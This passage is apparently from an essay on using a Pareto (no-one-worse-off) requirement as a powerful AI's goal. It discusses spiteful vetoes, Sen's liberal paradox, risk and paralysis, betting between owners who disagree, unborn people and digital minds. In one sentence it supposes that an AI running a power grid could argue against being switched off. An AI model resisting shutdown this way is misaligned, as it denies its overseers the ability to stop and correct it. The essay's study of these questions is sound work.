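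For eight billion people, the threshold for w is only about one part in eight billion because w is the weight a person puts on each other person's gain separately. Multiplying w by n − 1 gives s, the weight a person puts on the *average* gain of everyone else, and the threshold is s = 1. Resentment therefore rules out every shared gain only if people mind the average person's gain at least as much as they value their own. Below that threshold, resentment limits how unequal the gains can be. In a large population, each person has to receive at least about s times the average gain. If s is one half, everyone has to get at least about half the average.

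The model assumes that everyone resents everyone else equally, and that resentment grows in proportion to the gain. If people resent different neighbours by different amounts, an equal gain for all still passes as long as each person's weights add up to less than 1. If there are only two people, and they weigh each other's gains at a and b, both can gain whenever a × b is below 1, so one can be very spiteful if the other is mild enough. If only one person is spiteful, the others can always give him enough to win his agreement, as the heretics did. Goodwill makes things easier, because people who like each other may accept small losses for each other's sake.

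Without the assumption of proportion, growth can eventually make someone worse off, because their enjoyment of their own wealth may fade as they get richer while their resentment of other people's wealth doesn't. Bob's objection doesn't depend on the size of anyone's gain, so no value of w in the formula describes him.

### Rejected offers and relative incomes

In the *ultimatum game*, an economics experiment, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so measured in money, accepting any offer above zero is a Pareto improvement over rejecting it. Yet responders rejected 16% of offers on average, according to *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), in which Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer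 was 40% of the money.

In the model above, a responder who turns down 20 out of 100 must have a w greater than 20/80, or 0.25. Only a responder with a w above 1 would turn down an equal split, and responders almost never do that. The experiments therefore suggest that most people's ill will is well below the level that would rule out shared gains, provided the gains are divided evenly enough.

People who reject low offers in ultimatum games may not be acting out of ill will. Sally Blount (1995) compared responders who faced an offer from another player with responders who faced one drawn at random. On average, they wanted at least about $2.90 out of $10 from a player who would keep the rest, but only about $1.20 from a random draw. Much of what looks like dislike of the other person's gain seems to be a wish to punish unfair treatment. The experiment doesn't show whether people offered a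 poor share by a company's AI would react as they do to a greedy player or as they do to a lottery.

Larger sums also make people less willing to reject offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues found this across the experiments they collected. Steffen Andersen, Seda Ertaç and colleagues tested it for *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) in villages in north-east India, with sums of up to 20,000 rupees, around 200 days' pay. Only one of 24 responders rejected at that level, although the offers were generally small shares of the total. This supports Drexler's hope that great wealth would make people readier to agree, but one in 24 is still far too many for a rule that requires unanimity.

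Surveys suggest that many people also care how their income compares with other people's. In *Is more always better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

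If those people value income as the model assumes, their choice implies that s is above 0.29, since 50 − 25s exceeds 100 − 200s only above that value, but not that s is anywhere near 1. So the survey is compatible with a world full of Pareto improvements, though each person would insist on a decent share. The respondents, all at one school, were also choosing between hypothetical worlds. Choosing the one where others are poorer doesn't show that they would be willing to stop a neighbour's pay rise.

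Solnick and Hemenway found that people cared most about how they compared with others in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in holidays. Economists use the term *positional goods* for things whose value depends on having more or better than other people. Although an AI could give everyone longer holidays, it couldn't make everyone more attractive than average.

Drexler's scenario deals with status by keeping the order of wealth the same. If all incomes grow by the same factor, someone who cares about both their income and their rank gains income and keeps their rank. Someone who cares only about rank gains nothing, and a person near the top would count it as a loss if the poor caught up. Growth that preserves the ranking therefore doesn't harm people who care about status, but it can still harm people who want power over others. A man who wants servants who can't afford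 to leave loses when they can, and power over others can't increase for everyone at once.

Some people say they would accept being hurt themselves in order to hurt someone else. The commenter on Cederborg's post cited survey answers in which over 20% of people agreed that they would take a punch to make sure that someone they disliked got two. Taken literally, this means a w above 0.5 towards that one person. Over 16% said they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Far fewer might actually take the punch, since agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire has no consequences. But under the strict rule, the preferences of the few who meant it would have to count as much as everybody else's.

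### The prude, the lewd and the book

Preferences about other people's lives can make the Pareto idea conflict with even a little personal freedom. Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), which Cederborg cites as related to his own examples. Sen imagines two people, whom later writers call the prude and the lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, with three possible outcomes.

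| | The prude's ranking | The lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The lewd reads it |
| Worst | The lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let the lewd person read it. The lewd person would enjoy reading the book but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of the prude having to read it.

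Suppose that a society lets people decide about their own reading. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. The lewd person would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the lewd person reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both of them prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it, so by the Pareto condition the prude reading it is better. Each possibility is therefore worse than one of the others, and the society can't choose.

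Sen's theorem generalizes the book example. No method of social choice can work for every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and give each of at least two people the final say over a pair of options.

An AI with a Pareto requirement would not cycle between options, because it compares each one with a baseline. However, the way it restricts freedom would depend on that baseline. If nobody has the book, the AI could not give it to the lewd, because the prude objects. If the lewd is already reading it, the AI could take it away and give it to the prude, who doesn't want to read it, because both would consider this an improvement.

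One reply to Sen, which Allan Gibbard developed in 1974, is that people can give up their rights in a bargain. If the prude and the lewd both prefer that the prude read the book, they can sign a contract, and a liberal has no reason to stop them. Sen doubted that this solves the problem. Each would still want to break the contract, the prude by not reading the book and the lewd by reading it, so someone would have to watch them both. An AI could easily do that, but the monitoring would invade the privacy that liberals value. Sen also questioned whether they would sign, since the lewd might enjoy the idea of the prude's discomfort and still think that what the prude reads is none of his business.

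Robert Nozick replied, also in 1974, that rights remove certain matters from collective choice rather than forming part of a ranking of outcomes. Society then chooses among whatever is left. The prude leaves the book alone and the lewd reads it, even though both would prefer the reverse. This protects both of them, but the outcome isn't Pareto-efficient. An AI that took this approach would have a list of subjects on which it ignores even unanimous preferences, which is in effect an entitlement baseline.

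Sen concluded that unanimous preferences shouldn't always prevail, and that the reasons behind them matter. If society counts only each person's preference about what they read themselves, the prude doesn't read the book, the lewd does, and the conflict disappears.

### Leaving some preferences out

Several philosophers wanted to ignore some preferences, mostly because they worried about what happens when everyone's preferences are added up. If a million people each get a little pleasure from one person's humiliation, a utilitarian may have to approve of it. A Pareto requirement already protects the victim, but it needs exclusions so that one or two people like Bob can't block everyone else's gains.

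In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that a utilitarian tries to satisfy people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another. This rule covers the man who hates his neighbour, but not Bob, who thinks he is defending justice, or Intef and Ahmose, who bear nobody any malice. An AI applying it would also have to judge people's motives, and a spiteful person could learn to describe his spite as a principle.

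The commenter on Cederborg's post similarly proposed ignoring any preference for another person's suffering. If Gregg merely liked the sight of burning heretics, the AI could show him a convincing simulation. Cederborg answered that Gregg's wish concerns what happens to the heretics, so a simulation would not satisfy it. He also described George, who feels no hatred and simply thinks it would be rather nice if all heretics received a certain treatment, so a list of forbidden motives would probably not cover his.

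In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, which concern what a person gets, from external preferences, which concern what other people get, and excluded the external ones. In his example, a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' wishes in effect count twice. A Pareto requirement doesn't add up wishes, so no one's can count twice, but counting external preferences would let a person veto changes to other people's lives as well as their own.

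Dworkin's line is easier to apply than Harsanyi's, and Harsanyi later moved towards it. It excludes the objections of Gregg, Jeff and George whatever their motives, but it also excludes kind wishes for other people. H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that counting a neighbour's disinterested support isn't double counting, since the neighbour is a different person with one vote of their own. Ignoring a mother's wish for her son's happiness may do little harm if the AI counts the son himself, but ignoring a conservationist's wish to preserve a forest leaves no one to represent the forest.

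Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), looked for reasons to ignore such preferences that the people who hold them might accept. Many people have wishes they would rather not have and would be ashamed to defend in public. Someone who envies a friend's promotion doesn't usually want the government to act on that envy. Goodin also argued that if we count people's preferences out of respect for people, the same respect is a reason to ignore preferences that degrade others. The first argument is gentler because it lets people disown their envy, but it doesn't apply to Bob, who is proud of his view. The second does apply to him, but it relies on a standard of respect that he rejects.

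Cederborg's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences *about that person* the AI adopts. Gregg could still want Jeff punished, but the AI could not adopt this preference without giving Jeff a say. Cederborg treats a Pareto requirement as trillions of separate demands, many of them made by one person about another, and would give each person some control over the demands that refer only to that person. He considers this necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and he describes the idea as very underspecified.

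Giving people influence over whether others' preferences about them count has an advantage over the other exclusions, because the AI doesn't have to sort good motives from bad. Jeff can welcome his mother's hopes for him and refuse Gregg's. But it is hard to decide whom a preference is about. Gregg's wish for a world run on his religious principles mentions nobody in particular, yet fulfilling it would change Jeff's life completely. Intef's and Ahmose's wishes are only about stones, so giving each man influence over preferences about himself wouldn't help. And when two parents disagree about their child's schooling, each has a preference about someone too young to have a say.

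If designers count every preference, the AI may never be able to act. To leave some out, they must decide which concerns are legitimate, and people disagree about that as much as they disagree about whose interests matter most.

### A rule that most people might accept

Excluding a narrow set of preferences would need less agreement than a full theory of which preferences are legitimate. Designers could say, for example, that nobody may block a change merely because it makes someone else better off. People could still object to any effect on their own health, property, freedom or safety, and their wishes for others to do well would still count in favour of a change. Bob could still believe and say that heretics belong in hell, but his belief would not stop the AI from treating a heretic's migraine.

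People have accepted a similar bargain before without giving up their beliefs. European governments punished heresy for centuries, and most eventually stopped, although many of their citizens still thought their neighbours were damned. Each religious group gave up its power over the others partly in return for safety from them. The bargain with an AI would be attractive for the same reason, because each person would give up their veto over other people's affairs and none of the other eight billion people could veto theirs.

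The agreement has never been universal, though. According to the Pew Research Center, 79 countries and territories had laws against blasphemy in 2019, and 22 had laws against abandoning a religion. Some supporters of those laws would see the narrow rule as partisan in favour of liberals.

The rule also excludes some objections that deserve consideration. A responder who turns down 10 out of 100 is objecting to someone else's 90 because the division seems unfair. Under the narrow rule, an AI could give one person nearly all the gains and dismiss everyone else's protests as envy. Designers could answer that the rule for choosing among improvements, such as the Nash solution, should handle complaints about unfair shares. That is reasonable if the AI has such a rule. If it has only the Pareto requirement, denying a veto to people who resent others' gains also takes away poor people's power to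 bargain for a larger share.

Other people object to someone's gains because those gains threaten them. A neighbour who becomes a thousand times richer can buy up the houses on the street or hire a private army, and someone who objects to this is protecting their own home and safety, not being spiteful. The designers would have to count such objections and decide how likely a threat must be before it qualifies.

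With those allowances, people who agree on little else could support the narrow rule, including many who dislike the neighbours it protects. Gregg, Jeff and Bob would not see adopting the rule as a Pareto improvement. Whoever adopted it would have to overrule them, on the ground that another person's good fortune does not by itself harm them.

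## Risk, disagreement about facts, and who counts as everyone

Under that narrow rule, Bob could no longer stop the AI from treating a heretic's migraine. But the treatment could still harm somebody, and the AI might not know in advance who that would be.

Suppose an AI develops a health measure for a billion people, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year. The measure halves that chance, but it also kills one person in a million, and nobody can tell beforehand who will die from it.

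| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from existing causes | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Deaths from the measure itself | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Each person's risk of dying that year | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,996 |

An *ex ante* Pareto requirement, which considers people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, permits the measure because everyone becomes more likely to survive the year. An *ex post* requirement, which considers what actually happens to each person, forbids it because nearly all of the 1,000 people the measure kills would otherwise have lived. Allowing small losses wouldn't change that result, since death is a large loss, and neither would allowing compensation, since the dead can't receive it.

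Governments already accept measures like this one. The World Health Organization estimates that the oral polio vaccine paralyses about one in every 2.7 million children who take a first dose, and countries have used it to eliminate polio almost everywhere.

### Prospects and outcomes

If the AI could ask all billion people beforehand, each would have a selfish reason to say yes. Anyone who refused for the sake of the 1,000 would be asking everybody, including those 1,000, to live with twice the risk. Under the ex ante reading, the AI also doesn't have to weigh 500,000 lives against 1,000.

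The case for the ex post reading is that the people who die gain nothing from having had good odds. Many people also think that everyone has a right not to be killed, and that improving someone's odds doesn't cancel it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, use an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI won't brake for a pedestrian if stopping would result in the deaths of a greater number of patients inside. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's prospects. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. They find the ambulance just as objectionable in a world where every vehicle drives itself, so their objection doesn't seem to depend on the idea that the software stands in for a human driver and should follow a human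 driver's rules.

The ambulance differs from the health measure because everyone's prospects are equal when the town buys the ambulance, but by the time the software decides not to brake, it can identify exactly who will die. An AI would brake if it checked everyone's prospects again before each action, but not if it checked them only when it adopted the policy. The ex ante reading must therefore specify when prospects are assessed, and assessing them earlier permits more actions.

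Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against relying on prospects even when nobody imposes any harm. In their example, Adam and Bill, both aged ten, will soon go blind from natural causes. A stranger, Teresa, can give them both one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second leaves one boy with full sight and his companion with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each boy has an even chance of getting full sight.

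| Medicine | If Adam is lucky (Adam, Bill) | If Bill is lucky (Adam, Bill) | Each boy's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives both boys better prospects, but Teresa cares especially about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which boy would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine for the other boy's sake. She therefore knows that she would choose it if she knew everything, so she should choose it now.

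The argument does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake, or when everyone gains or loses together, because further information might then change Teresa's mind. It also depends on her concern for the worse-off boy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve add that an equal chance of full sight may be a kind of fairness, and that this could be enough to favour the risky medicine.

Different AIs would reach different decisions about the health measure if they decided as they would with full information. A fully informed AI would know which 500,000 people the measure would save and which 1,000 it would kill. If it gave priority to the worst off and had no special rule against killing, it would still choose the measure, since all of these people stand to lose the same thing. If it followed a strict Pareto requirement, it would refuse, whoever those people were.

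Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also discuss the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. When a patient has asked a doctor to look after her interests, the doctor has good reason to decide by her expected harms and benefits. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that a public body must also consider the women who will die early from undetected cancers. An AI that served a billion people would resemble a personal doctor in some ways and a public body in others.

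Better information can make the ex ante reading as strict as the ex post one. Suppose the measure kills only the carriers of a rare gene. An AI that tested everyone could exempt the carriers, and both readings would then permit the measure. But if the measure worked through the water supply, the AI couldn't exempt anyone. Once it knew who the carriers were, even the ex ante reading would forbid the measure, so the AI would have a reason not to run the test. In a similar case, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that Teresa could not justify her choice to Bill if she could easily have found out what would happen to him and didn't.

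Even without a test, the person described as "whoever carries the gene" is certain to die, while each person the AI can name has excellent prospects. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante principle is not fully defined. It considers two ways to complete the definition and finds that one turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism.

### Why the strict reading could forbid everything

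An AI that went strictly by outcomes might be unable to do anything at all. MacAskill and Mogensen developed their paralysis argument against moral theories that treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, but much of it applies to a Pareto requirement too. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Almost any action changes who is born. A drive to the shops slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. An action that affects 700,000 days of people's lives in any way has probably changed at least one conception.
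2. The people born as a result go on to affect others. Some will cause fatal crashes that would not have happened otherwise, and some will prevent crashes. Over the centuries, both numbers may reach the thousands or more.
3. A person has stronger reasons not to do harm than to prevent an equal harm or to provide an equal benefit.
4. Nobody has more reason to expect these remote harms from driving to the shops than from staying at home. But the harms that follow from driving are harms the driver does, while someone who stays at home merely allows harm.
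5. The remote effects matter far more in total than the foreseeable ones, so the benefits of the trip can't justify it.

It follows that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and conclude that some part of the usual moral theory must be revised.

A strict ex post requirement leads to the same result more directly. If a single person dies in a crash that would not have happened in the baseline, the plan fails, however many crashes it prevents. The health measure would affect a billion person-days every day. Since changing one conception takes 700,000 person-days, the measure would change more than 1,400 conceptions a day. It would fail the requirement even if the medicine itself killed nobody.

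The philosopher James Lenman has suggested that people can ignore effects they couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it is hard to say what counts as foreseeable. If people could ignore any outcome below a certain probability, they could ignore a small risk of killing one person, but also the same risk of killing a million. Lenman's suggestion would help an AI with good forecasts even less than it helps a person. The AI might not know who would crash, but it could predict that a new road scheme would cause 300 deaths and prevent 400.

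Another reply is that remote harms come about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms dealer should refuse to supply a murderous dictator even if a competitor will make the sale. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds that we might blame the arms dealer, but we don't blame every supplier whose goods made some murder possible. This seems right about a person who drives out to buy milk. It helps less with an AI that can predict how people will respond to its plans. It also doesn't fit very well with a Pareto requirement, which depends only on whether people end up worse off. Designers would have to add a theory of who is responsible.

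An action can also count as doing harm when the chain of causes is long and tangled. Suppose a magician's box contains millions of unknown mechanisms, and pressing its button will somehow leave a man in the front row dead. Whoever presses the button has killed him. An AI that understood the mechanisms would have even less of an excuse.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, and the person on top lies still until the other suffocates, the person on top has done more than allow a death. An AI that already ran a country's power grid could make a similar argument against switching itself off. This would give it a reason to keep working, but it wouldn't make any of its other plans safe for everyone.

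The most useful reply for an AI is that, ex ante, no particular person can expect to be worse off because of a drive to the shops. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because it would also permit the ambulance to kill someone. But people can object to the ambulance and still accept the drive, because the ambulance's software can identify the person it is about to kill, while nobody can tell who will die because of a traffic delay. Designers could have the AI judge an action by its outcomes when it can identify a victim in advance, and by people's prospects otherwise. This rule would permit the health measure and forbid the ambulance from killing, but it would no longer guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

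MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. People who act to improve the very long-term future, for example by preventing human extinction, can justify the remote harms they cause by the remote good they expect to do. This solution is extremely demanding because it seems to permit little else. An AI with good forecasts would be better than anyone at improving the long-term future, but a strict Pareto requirement would still forbid it from causing those harms.

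Good forecasts would also let such an AI warn a driver about a coming crash. But the warning would change other people's journeys, so the AI would have to keep preventing the harms that its last warning would otherwise cause.

### When people agree for opposite reasons

People's prospects depend on probabilities, and people disagree about those. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and being killed at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, which is slightly better than not fighting. By their own beliefs the duel is a Pareto improvement, and an AI that relied on those beliefs could help them fight it. But the duel is worth fighting only if a man's chance of winning is above five in six, and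 that can't be true for both of them.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people want the same thing for conflicting reasons. His example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they think backward. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add only a little convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, since their reasons cancel out. The people may still have a democratic right to whatever they vote for, but he treats that as a separate principle.

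One remedy is to respect unanimous preferences only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler call this the *restricted Pareto condition*. They prove that a society that follows this condition and maximises expected utility must use fixed weights to combine its members' utilities and fixed weights to combine their probabilities. Somebody must therefore choose weights for people's beliefs, in addition to the weights for their interests that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

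The restricted condition does not cover many good deals between people who disagree. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that accepts more of them. Everyone must prefer the plan by their own beliefs, and at least one set of beliefs, if everyone shared it, must also make them all prefer the plan. Suppose Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and Barry gives it only 30%. He invests $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above one in six, and Agnes risks none of her own money, so many shared beliefs would make the deal attractive to both, and it passes. The duel and a simple bet on the price of oil both fail, because at any shared probability one side can gain only what the other loses.

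The test requires only that a suitable belief exists, not that it is true, so a far-fetched belief could let a bad plan pass. But Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who don't assign a definite probability to everything. The *common-taste Pareto principle*, discussed in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), instead respects unanimity when people agree about how good the outcomes are, even if they disagree about the probabilities.

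Agreement about probabilities can also mislead. Mongin describes an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then tells an observer that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball was probably black. The observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is two, and the conclusion that both people reasonably reached is wrong.

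*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the restricted condition, which can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information. An AI that talked to millions of people would often know things they hadn't told one another. It could tell people what the others know before asking what they want, though some may have told it things in confidence.

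### Rewarding the better predictor

Some disagreements about facts persist however long people discuss them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an AI that acts for two owners who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this bet to sharing the cake equally, which gives each of them 20.

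The bet fails the no-betting test. If Alice and Bob both thought the chance of red was p, Alice would expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, but sharing gives them a total of 40, so no shared belief can make both prefer the bet.

Critch and Russell prove that if a policy is Pareto-efficient by each owner's own beliefs, the AI must in effect keep settling bets like this one. It starts with a weight for each owner, w_A and w_B. At each step it chooses the action that maximises

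w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B,

where P_A is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to everything the AI has observed so far, and E_A is her expected utility by her own beliefs. P_B and E_B are the same quantities for Bob. Whoever predicts better therefore gains influence. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* derives the same rule and notes that the AI doesn't just trust the better predictor's forecasts more. It also cares more about what that person wants.

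Suppose the robot divides a new cake every evening and starts with equal weights. Alice thinks each day has a 60% chance of rain, Bob thinks 40%, and neither ever changes their mind. Every rainy day multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every dry day divides it by 1.5. The robot gives one of them the whole cake once that person's weight is more than twice the other's.

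| Rainy days minus dry days | Alice's weight relative to Bob's | That evening's cake |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.44 | All to Bob |
| 0 | 1 | Half each |
| 1 | 1.5 | Half each |
| 2 | 2.25 | All to Alice |
| 20 | about 3,300 | All to Alice |

Both like this arrangement at the start, because each expects to get nearly every cake before long. If it really rains on 60% of days, then after a hundred days there will have been about twenty more rainy days than dry ones, and Bob will almost never eat cake again.

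A Pareto requirement doesn't force an AI to make these bets. The theorem applies to efficient policies, and if the baseline is no cake, the robot can meet the requirement by cutting every cake in half. But two owners who each wanted the best deal according to their own beliefs would ask for the bets. Critch and Russell see an advantage in this, because rival countries might agree to share one powerful AI instead of racing to build their own if each expected its own predictions to come true.

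The country that lost would then have a strong reason to break the agreement. Forecasting takes money and data, so the rule would tend to favour countries with plenty of both. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* points out that the owners may also gain by misreporting their beliefs.

An AI might also know more about the weather than either owner. If it let Bob bet against evidence it already had, it would be helping Alice exploit him. It could show them both the evidence, which might end the disagreement. If Bob didn't believe the AI, it would have to choose between letting him lose and overruling him.

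### People not yet born

An AI also needs to know whose prospects and beliefs to consider. The billion people in the health example were all alive when the AI decided, but most of the people a powerful AI could affect may not exist yet.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a society that can either conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for a long time. But the two policies lead people to meet and have children at different times, so eventually nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. If the people who inherit the depleted world have lives worth living, depletion has not made them worse off, because they would never have been born under conservation. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. He thought depletion was still wrong, even though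 it is hard to name anyone it harms.

A Pareto requirement would let an AI choose a policy of depletion that made everyone alive today richer and left poisoned rivers for the people of 2300, because none of those people would exist without the policy. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by one ordinary action also owed their existence to it. A plan that changed the daily routine of everyone on Earth would probably reach that point in little more than a human lifetime, since it would change almost every conception within a year or so. If the requirement were applied strictly to outcomes, an AI could hardly do anything without risking harm to people alive today, while almost nothing it did to later generations would count as harm.

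Designers could try to fix this by counting never being born as a loss. But then a plan would be ruled out if even one child who would have been born in the baseline was not born. Almost any large action changes who is born, so this rule would forbid nearly all of them.

They could instead require that whoever lives in 2300 be at least as well off as the people who would otherwise have lived then. Parfit's society could no longer choose depletion, but the AI would have to compare the welfare of different people, which the Pareto idea was supposed to make unnecessary. Or they could require that everyone in the future have things such as clean water and a stable climate. That avoids the comparison, but it adds entitlements that people would have to agree on. Some philosophers say that a person can be harmed without being worse off than they would have been, for example by being born into constant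 pain. An AI that used this idea would need a list of conditions that are bad in themselves.

### Animals and artificial minds

Animals can be better or worse off, but they can't say what they would accept in exchange for a loss. If the requirement covers every animal that can suffer, an AI can't plough a field, because ploughing kills mice. If it covers only people, an AI could make eggs slightly cheaper by moving hens into smaller cages. Many people would object on the hens' behalf, but they couldn't stop the change, because the narrow rule that stops Bob from blocking cures lets people veto only what affects their own lives. Even a rule that included hens might not protect the next generation, since those birds might never have hatched if the cages had stayed larger. Designers could ban cruelty without giving animals a veto, but they would have to decide what counts as cruelty and when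 human needs justify it.

AI systems may have interests too, though people are much less sure of this than they are about hens. In Perrier's model of an economy with advanced AI, an institution gives each agent a status weight from 0 to 1, and Pareto comparisons include every agent whose weight is above zero. A program with a weight of 0.01 can therefore block a plan just as effectively as a person with a weight of 1, whereas a rule that added up interests could give the program's doubtful interests less influence. If designers include every system that might conceivably suffer, a chatbot could stop a hospital from being built, but if they require strong evidence first, they may leave out beings that do suffer.

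Digital minds could be copied in minutes. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that their numbers could grow very quickly, and that some might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, but giving resources to whoever benefits most could leave humans with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of the resources and humans get 0.01%, which could still leave humans much better off than they are today if the future is rich enough. A Pareto requirement that uses today as the baseline would permit both that division and one in which humans keep 99.99%.

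Copying an AI system can increase its share when members divide the gains, though it doesn't strengthen a veto, because one objection is already enough. Suppose two people and one AI system share 10 units under the Nash bargaining solution, each values every unit equally, and all get nothing if they don't agree. Each receives 3.33 units. If the AI system becomes eight copies before the bargaining starts, each of the ten members receives 1 unit, so the copies receive 8 in total. A company could also acquire a veto by creating a mind that would suffer if a rival's plan went ahead.

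Designers could prevent this by counting only those who exist on a certain date. The AI could then create a billion digital servants after that date, and the goal would not limit how it treated them. If the servants did count, whether deleting them was a loss would depend on the baseline. It might not be a loss by the no-AI baseline, since none of them would exist without the AI, but it would be by the stepwise baseline, which would give every mind that somebody created a permanent claim to electricity. Perrier points out that institutions would also need a rule for minds that merge or split. If an operator runs a thousand identical copies of a mind and switches off all but one, that rule would determine whether 999 individuals have died or one has carried on.

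Existing members could vote on whom to admit, but they would have an interest in keeping others out. If admission had required a unanimous vote, a single slaveholder could have excluded everyone he enslaved.
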